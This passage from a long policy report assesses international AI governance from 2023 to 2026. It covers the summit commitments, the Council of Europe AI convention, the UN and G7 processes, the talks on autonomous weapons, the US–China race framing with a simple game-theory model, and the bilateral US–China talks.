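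Within about a year, the word "safety" had gone from the names of the two leading institutes and of the network:

- In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and leave bias and free speech aside.
- In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission emphasised voluntary agreements with industry, national security and the evaluation of foreign AI systems.
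- In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

These changes fit the panel's description of governance framed around national security better than they fit a turn to economic benefit. They also affected the institutes' names more than their testing, since an institute can check whether a model helps with a biological weapon under the heading of either safety or security. Work in other areas, such as discrimination, suffers, and trust may suffer too, because officials who see a rival's models as a security threat will be less willing to test them together.

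Government-backed institutes of this kind have also spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but they mostly lack power. The British and American institutes usually depend on developers' permission to test unreleased models, and neither can stop a release, whatever it finds.

### The Seoul company commitments

The summits came closest to restraining developers with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted on the first day in Seoul and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not bring the risk below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish frameworks setting this out before the Paris summit.

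Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by late 2025. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI), had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)*. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, mentions that IBM and Samsung published similar documents, and counting these would raise the total to fourteen. The Chinese companies may also have had unpublished plans. Seventeen Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary commitments to manage risks throughout a model's life, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus (2025)*.

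The promise made in Seoul probably caused some of the twelve companies to publish frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks (2024)* counted only four companies with a framework in September 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the promise. More than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025 (2025)*. Since the update counts "at least 12" companies with frameworks, few companies outside the Seoul group can have published one. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered but does not prove it, because companies that already planned a framework had more reason to sign.

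In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The criteria drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

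Vagueness weakens the companies' promise not to deploy a dangerous model more than it weakens their other promises. Each company agreed to take advice on its thresholds from governments and others, but it sets the thresholds itself and judges whether a model has crossed them. A developer under pressure to release a model can decide that its safeguards are good enough, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule it.

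### Whether this counts as progress

Of the four measures, standing institutions are the best evidence against the verdict of "no progress". In 2023 there was no international report on frontier risks and no network of public bodies to test for them. Both now exist, and both have survived a change of government in Washington and two summits where their work drew little interest. Bengio writes in his foreword that "we are making progress towards understanding these risks", and his supporters can argue that governments will not accept costly rules until they agree on the facts. Climate policy developed in that order. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and signed a convention in 1992.

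The reply is that understanding has not constrained any developer. Governments set up a committee to negotiate a climate treaty in December 1990, the same year as the first scientific report, but none of the four AI summits started treaty negotiations. The summits created no legal duties either. Any legal force comes from lawmakers, who have begun to turn some of the voluntary practices into requirements. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contained a commitment to adopt a safety framework much like those promised in Seoul.

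The summits' record on shared texts has worsened since 2024. The most recent agreed language on dangerous capabilities comes from the Seoul summit, and China did not sign that text.

It is harder to judge whether the summits changed what companies do. The frameworks are a real change, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report. The safeguards addressed the same danger the Seoul ministers had described. But the companies still released the models, and some had made their own rules for such cases before the summit. Leading developers also became less open, which makes it harder for outsiders to see any improvement the summits may have brought. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose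 about their models, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

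## Which international agreements on AI are binding

In early December 2026, no treaty devoted to AI was in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has concluded one, but too few signatories have ratified it. The panel's complaint that AI agreements lack legal force therefore holds for nearly all those governments have made since 2023, but its claim that the texts have no normative effect is harder to defend.

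### How a text comes to bind a state

A treaty usually goes through six steps before it changes what anyone has to do:

1. Governments agree on a mandate, which sets the subject, the deadline and sometimes the legal form of the result. Then they negotiate the text.
2. They adopt the final wording and open it for signature. A state that signs should not undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty.
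3. Each state ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. This can take years or never happen. The United States signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it.
4. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force for those states.
5. They put its duties into national law. In some countries courts can apply a treaty directly, while in others, including Britain, parliament has to pass an act first. A treaty between governments normally reaches a private AI developer only through this step.
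6. Somebody checks that the states comply. A treaty may provide for inspectors or a court, but many treaties only require governments to report on themselves.

The summit declarations are not binding, because their drafters did not intend them to become treaties. The Council of Europe's convention has reached the ratification stage. Governments have only just agreed to begin drafting an agreement on autonomous weapons.

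Older treaties cover some uses of AI without mentioning it. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make biological weapons, even if a chatbot helped. The laws of war apply to a drone that picks its own targets, and Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains responsible for using it lawfully. A few trade agreements mention AI but require little. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, only commits them to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI.

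Any count of binding texts depends on what the compiler includes. The Hariri Foundation's AI Reports Observatory lists 103 documents, six of them binding. Most of those six are regional or national laws, so even fewer are binding agreements between states. The panel also complained that the results are scattered, and Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* supports this, describing a field that is fragmenting further as it expands.

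### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. China did not take part. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a notice from the American policy group CAIDP. The first governments signed it that September.

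A state that joins the treaty must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design until its retirement. It must assess and reduce the risks, and consider banning uses it finds incompatible with human rights. DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024) highlights two fairly concrete duties: people must know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its decisions.

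The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries the AI100 panel. Article 3 excludes national defence. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The article also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a model that gives real help with biological weapons, and study it in-house, largely outside the convention's scope.

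Each state also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies or address the risks by other means. In the declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway says it will apply the principles and duties to companies, the EU says it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". Two parties bound by the same treaty could therefore require quite different things of the same company.

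The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed it in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen are members of the organisation, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so in late October.

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

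The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden. President Trump's science adviser has since rejected global governance of AI outright, so ratification looks unlikely while Trump is in office. China cannot sign at present, because countries that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

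Enforcement of the convention will be light. Governments must report within two years of joining on what they have done, and they meet to discuss how the convention is working. It sets up no court, and DailyAI notes that it seems to lack specific sanctions such as fines. A government that ignored it would mostly risk embarrassment, as it would if it ignored a declaration, although judges in countries that apply treaties directly might take the convention more seriously.

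The convention is therefore only a partial exception to the panel's claim. Several dozen governments, including the US government of the time, agreed on a binding text about AI within about two years. But most of them already had similar laws on the subject, and they left out the military and security uses over which they compete.

### The UN, the G7 and China's proposed organisation

The G7, the UN and China all held large meetings on AI within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings. None of the bodies involved can impose rules on AI developers.

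| Body | What it can do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Hold discussions among all 193 member states | Takes part, at working level in 2026 | Takes part as a member state |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Publish assessments of the evidence | No government seats; 40 individual experts | No government seats; 40 individual experts |
| G7 | Adopt political declarations and run voluntary reporting by companies | Member | Not a member |
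| World AI Cooperation Organization | Nothing yet; 29 countries have signed its founding agreement | Outside | Proposed it and is due to host it in Shanghai |

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue after member states committed to one in the non-binding Global Digital Compact of 2024. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, gave every member state a seat alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups, which no earlier international forum on AI had done. The second will be in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not yet authorised a third, so the dialogue barely meets the test for a standing institution.

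The scientific panel is more firmly established, with a three-year mandate and a report due each year. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair it. According to its first report, governments face an awkward choice because they need evidence to make good rules, but clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The report also estimates that AI agents' ability to complete software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling them lag behind. At that rate, the agents' ability would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the dialogue's first and second sessions.

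It also estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. That supports the AI100 panel's claim that two countries dominate, but the United States has five times as much as China, and American rules alone would cover most of the total. The UN experts made no policy recommendations. Bengio and Ressa argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence, which is a sensible precaution and leaves diplomats to propose rules.

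The Security Council is the UN body that can bind all members, and both the United States and China can veto its decisions. The panel's condition is therefore literally true for a rule imposed through the UN, which cannot pass unless both countries at least allow it.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 for generative AI and other advanced models. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and later a framework in which companies report how they manage risks. Ministers updated the framework in May 2026. A month later, at the summit in Évian, France, the leaders adopted nine declarations but did not mention the process in any of them. They did call for AI systems that suit the user's age and for joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Voluntary reporting may suit the G7, since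 many of the developers are based in its member countries, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to take part.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 as a place for countries to share innovation. An agreement that founds an international organisation is normally a treaty, so this one may become binding before most of the safety texts do. It would mainly bind members to the organisation's own rules, such as those on membership and budgets. Specialists at the discussion reported by Brookings saw it as an exercise in optics without clear commitments, and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They spoke anonymously and largely from a Western perspective. The organisation could matter to poorer countries if it gave them real technical help, even without any rules on safety.

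### The agreement on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, eleven days after AI100 published its report, governments agreed to start drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. Governments had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The convention has separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts.

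The governments are to "elaborate" an instrument, and their experts have until 2028 to report. The decision does not require the result to be legally binding, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, but it does not rule that out either. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and the ICRC had asked for them within a year.

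Supporters of a treaty got less than they wanted because the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the others negotiated informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. In the last hours, several supporters of a treaty, including Austria and Brazil, softened their demands for fear of leaving with nothing.

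China was not on that list of opponents. In earlier rounds it backed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, though it defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. The November dispute was therefore not a US–China dispute. An understanding between the two countries might have removed the American objection, but Russia could still have blocked the result.

Opinions of the outcome differed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose diplomat chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026), campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, described it as both a significant achievement and a glass half full or half empty.

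The new mandate is an advance on the old one, but a small one for three years' work. In 2023 governments told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature, according to a UN (2025) document. The experts did so, and by December 2025 they had provisionally agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft, defines it as a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Their task has now moved from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself.

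Legal duties on autonomous weapons are still years away. States have used the same convention to ban lasers designed to blind people, which the ICRC cites as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread. Governments adopted the laser protocol in October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998, after 20 states had accepted it. A protocol on autonomous weapons adopted in November 2028 and ratified at the same pace would take effect in the summer of 2031.

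If the panel's verdict of "no progress" covers only the talks on AI safety, the agreement doesn't count against it, because the weapons talks are older and belong to disarmament. If the verdict also covers military AI, it is slightly too strong, because the September report is a shared text and the new mandate goes further than the last. The panel could fairly answer that no state has accepted an obligation or given up a weapon. The states that develop these weapons resisted most that week, which fits the panel's explanation. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, offered a simpler explanation, telling the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

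### Whether non-binding texts can change conduct

Lawmakers can give a non-binding text legal force by copying it into law. The OECD's definition of an AI system comes from a non-binding recommendation, and both the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act use it with small changes. Something similar may have happened in China. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the International AI Safety Report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide how officials track risks. Their claim is second-hand, and Chinese lawmakers might have arrived at such broad categories independently. If the claim is right, a non-binding report has influenced the law of one of the two countries whose cooperation the panel considers essential.

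Banking has a longer record of using non-binding standards. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, cannot make law. Since 1988 it has published standards for how much capital banks should hold, and most countries with large banks have written them into their own rules. One reason is that foreign regulators and investors may be wary of a bank from a country with lax standards. AI developers face only the beginnings of such pressure. Regulators can examine a bank's accounts, but customers and foreign governments usually cannot see how carefully a developer tested its model.

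Diplomats' behaviour also suggests that non-binding texts matter. Another UN transcript shows that, before the experts on autonomous weapons adopted their report in September, Turkey stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones. The elements could not have created obligations anyway, but governments make such statements partly out of legal habit and partly because agreed language tends to return in later negotiations, where it is awkward to oppose what they have already accepted.

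The governments that copied the OECD's definition or the Basel standards were already willing to regulate, and the text saved them work or helped them coordinate, so these examples give much less reason to expect a voluntary text to restrain a government or company that sees an advantage in going ahead. The company frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are an intermediate case, since developers published them but kept control over whether to release a model.

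Negotiating a voluntary text can even make a binding one less likely, by using up the time available to agree on it. Opponents of the American proposal raised this objection in Geneva. Work on optional guidelines would have taken five years, until 2031, and by then many armies might have bought the weapons in question and trained their soldiers to depend on them.

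## Why the United States and China treat AI as a race

The panel faulted the United States and China for treating AI development as a "competition that they must win", in Kommersant's rendering. This framing of AI as a race between states with one winner appears throughout American policy in 2025 and 2026. Chinese plans also contain competitive passages, but they give at least as much space to using AI across the economy and gaining a say in global rules.

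### The American documents

The main statement of American policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". Its three signatories, including Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, say the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and recall its victory in the space race. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In most industries the second-largest producer does well, so the case for a race depends heavily on this claim that the leader's advantages will last.

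The plan covers safety mostly as a matter of national security. The White House wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that dangers found in American models would show what adversaries would soon have. The White House also conceded, in a passage reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It wanted research to fix this because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. On this view, there is little conflict between safety and speed, since safer systems help the United States win.

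Cooperation in the plan means cooperation with allies. Washington would sell them complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they do not turn to rivals, and would press them to copy its export controls. It would also try to counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the UN and the OECD. The White House proposes to work with "allies and partners" on screening orders for synthetic DNA, even though a pathogen made in one country could endanger all the others.

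Later orders kept this framing. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws described the country as racing adversaries for supremacy. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day he presented an accord with technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

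Trump has been blunter than the documents. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two weeks later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he rejected working with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He has also argued that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

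### The Chinese documents

China has separate plans for governing AI internationally and for developing it at home. Premier Li Qiang announced the governance plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan came out. It has thirteen elements, according to Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, China wants a consensus-based framework anchored in the UN, with countries coordinating on risk testing, incident response and transparency. It also wants governance that respects national sovereignty and does not discriminate between countries. A ban on discrimination would give Beijing an argument against American chip controls, and an emphasis on sovereignty would help it deflect criticism of censorship and surveillance.

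It is tempting to put the two plans of July 2025 side by side and conclude that America wants victory and China wants cooperation. But the American plan covers everything from power stations to diplomacy, whereas the Chinese one, as Atlantic Council notes, concentrates on international governance. China's plans for its own industry make a fairer comparison, and they are more competitive:

- In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
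- In August 2025 the "AI Plus" policy set targets for use. New kinds of smart devices and AI agents are to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030.
- In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications. They also called for better laws and ethical rules on AI.

The language of commanding heights is competitive, and a country can become the world's main centre of innovation only by overtaking another. The targets for use are not competitive, because both countries could reach 90 per cent. None of these goals goes as far as the "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" that Trump demands at the front of the American plan. The panel's phrase therefore fits the United States almost word for word, but fits China only in part.

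### Who blames whom

By September 2026, Trump and Xi also spoke differently about AI in public. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump rejected any slowdown while China pursued its own rules.

The countries' positions in the race may partly explain this. The leading country gives up more by accepting limits or sharing its technology, while a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader. The Chinese government would call for cooperation whether it was sincere or opportunistic, so its sincerity cannot be judged from those calls alone. China's record is mixed, since it endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the more demanding Seoul texts.

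Trump presents competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI at home, arguing that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Beijing says Americans use safety as a cover for holding China back.

An essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in September 2026 shows most clearly why China is suspicious. Amodei called for slower AI development and wrote that pacing it globally would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on chips. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reports.

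Amodei's two proposals are consistent, because a bigger lead would give American developers time to slow down without losing first place. From Beijing's perspective, however, he is asking China to cooperate and stay behind. Some people close to the Chinese government still want to talk. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said that same week that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation is growing.

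### Chip export controls

The two governments' actions also feed mutual suspicion. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In its action plan, the White House justified the controls by saying that computing power brings both economic growth and new military capabilities. It proposed extending them to components of chipmaking machines and threatening tariffs against allies that sell China what the United States withholds. It also wanted to explore using location features on chips to detect those smuggled into forbidden countries.

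Beijing describes US export controls as containment and has responded with export controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

The proposal on location features had a quicker effect. Eight days after the American plan came out, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain whether its products could be tracked or shut down from abroad. The regulator cited American calls for such features, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The proposal was meant to prevent smuggling, but it gave China another reason to develop its own chips, and export controls can achieve less as China makes progress on them.

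Chinese success under the controls causes alarm in turn. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 convinced many Americans they were falling behind.

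American policy has been less single-minded than this language suggests. Trump's administration blocked sales of some Nvidia and AMD chips to China in the spring of 2025, then promised in mid-July to allow them, about a week before it published a plan for winning the race. A government that thought the race decisive would have little reason to sell its rival equipment, though it might if it believed, as Nvidia has argued, that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips matters more than the computing power they gain.

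### The distillation dispute

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

ABC News reported in September 2026 that the United States had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. In its action plan, the White House had already made the underlying complaint that adversaries free-ride on American innovation and investment. China responded by accusing the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", which leaves open whether the copying took place.

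It is unclear how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. The more they have gained, the more reason American developers have to restrict access to their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do in China. Such restrictions could hinder joint safety work, because a Chinese institute testing an American model would need to send it questions in bulk, as developers do for distillation.

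### The dispute over open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Most American frontier models are closed, while China is trying to get its cheaper, open models adopted around the world.

Some of the adopters are American. By September 2026 Chinese models had gained traction with companies in the United States, according to ABC News.

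The White House wrote in its 2025 plan that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". It wanted Chinese models tested for censorship and hidden backdoors, and said it was concerned that adversaries' AI systems could bring security weaknesses and foreign influence into critical infrastructure and the wider American economy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open models of its own to counter China.

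China generally argues that American restrictions would keep AI in few hands. In his 2025 Shanghai speech, Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with poorer countries. This argument is likely to appeal to governments that cannot afford American models. It does not resolve the worry about backdoors, though testing could at least partly do so.

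This dispute may be the most awkward one for safety. If the United States responds to Chinese open models by releasing stronger open models of its own, both countries will be publishing models whose safeguards users can remove, and neither will be able to recall them.

### A worked example

A simple game, which does not come from the AI100 panel, can illustrate how two governments might both end up racing even if each would prefer that neither did.

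Suppose each government either restrains its developers or lets them race. If both restrain, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

If Beijing holds back, Washington gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to Beijing. So both race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help on its own, because each side would still do better by breaking it.

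Now suppose that each side would detect the other's cheating with probability *d*, after which both race. A cheat gets 4 if undetected and 1 if detected, so cheating yields on average:

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

Keeping the promise yields 3 as long as the other side keeps it too. Cheating therefore stops paying once *d* exceeds 1/3. The victim of cheating gets 0 if it notices nothing and 1 if it finds out, which averages *d*. With *d* at 1/2, a government's points are:

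| Its own choice | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | 1 |

Each government now does best to restrain itself if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose a government believes the other will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint then has an expected value of 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and racing has one of 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 1/2, meaning the government thinks the other is more likely than not to restrain itself.

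Better detection reduces the trust required. For any *d* above 1/3, *p* has to exceed (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). When *d* is 0.8, *p* only has to exceed 1/8.

Public statements matter in this version of the game because they affect *p*. When Trump says that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", he gives Beijing a reason to expect the United States to race. The belief that China is extracting capabilities from American models likewise gives Washington a reason to expect China to race.

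The belief that one must win makes the problem harder. If racing while the other side holds back is worth 10 points instead of 4, cheating yields an average of 10 − 9*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection. Each side then does better by matching the other's restraint only if *d* exceeds 7/9, or about 78 per cent. If the panel is right about how the two governments think, they would need much better verification than rivals with less at stake.

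### What the game leaves out

The game treats each country as a single player, but companies develop the frontier models and also compete with rivals in their own country. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, but Trump refused. So some of the Americans most willing to slow AI development were running the companies racing to build it. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest has some basis, since a coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers, but self-interest would not make their warnings wrong.

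Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A few countries have more influence. The White House acknowledges in its action plan that America shares its near-monopolies on many parts of chipmaking with close allies. If those allies enforced export controls more loosely or more strictly, they would change what China could gain by racing.

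Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. Suppose they play the original game repeatedly and each can see after every round what the other did. If each would respond to a betrayal by racing in every later round, restraint can last if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. But this threat works only if both sides expect later rounds to matter, and someone who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" expects the first decisive lead to end the game.

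Finally, a disaster could harm both countries, whoever caused it. Suppose that racing by either side lowers both countries' payoffs by *c* points on average. Racing alone then yields 4 − *c*, so if *c* is greater than 1, each country does better to hold back as long as the other does, even if nobody can detect cheating. But if the other side is already racing and a second racer would add little to the danger, a country that held back would bear about the same risk and also lose the race. Fear of disaster can therefore keep two cautious governments from starting a race but may not stop one already under way.

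Much of the disagreement about slowing down concerns the size of *c*. Amodei thinks the danger is serious enough to justify a slowdown, while Trump said in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Major incidents would settle the disagreement but do great harm, and Garekar thinks global cooperation is unlikely before they occur.

### Whether China is in the same race

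Some analysts think "race" is the wrong word for what China is doing. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss why the two strategies differ. American companies are using enormous computing power to pursue the most capable models, while China's AI Plus targets aim for wide use of AI, for which a cheap model may be good enough. Liu and Widder object to the race framing more broadly, because the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked.

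The weakness of this view is that China's choices may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. A developer that cannot buy enough computing power will emphasise efficiency and wide use, whatever it wants. Chinese models have also made major advances despite the controls, and the State Council's goal for 2030 concerns leadership in innovation as well as use. The way Chinese companies used a much larger supply of chips would be better evidence than any official plan. If they used it to train ever larger models, their aims would look much like those of their American competitors.

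The question matters for negotiators because the two countries may want different things from an agreement. If China mainly wants AI in wide use, a limit on training the most powerful models would hinder it relatively little. The same limit would hold the United States back where it leads and leave China free to spread its open models. In return, Washington might ask for limits on releasing open weights, which would hinder China more.

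## US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China held one official round of talks on AI under President Biden, stopped for about two years, and resumed in 2026. By December of that year they had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, though neither agreement is binding. The verdict of "no progress" is therefore slightly too harsh, even for the two countries the panel considers decisive, but there is no public evidence that the talks have restrained any AI developer or military.

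### The talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after both governments endorsed the Bletchley declaration. They agreed that officials should talk about the risks of advanced AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported that they would.

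The officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Staff from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. Each delegation explained how its government approached AI risk. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Those restrictions were the subject that mattered most to China, but the American side had ruled out bargaining over them in advance. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

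The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and neither required the two countries to do anything differently.

The most specific result came at Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. This was already American policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review contained a similar commitment, but the two countries had never stated it jointly.

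The Lima statement covers only the decision to launch, so each country remains free to use AI in earlier steps, such as interpreting radar signals or recommending targets. A president with ten minutes to decide may have little chance to question the software's output. Neither side can check whether the other is complying, because satellite images show missile silos but not the software running in a command centre. The two governments were able to agree largely because neither had wanted to let a machine make the launch decision.

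### The pause and the restart

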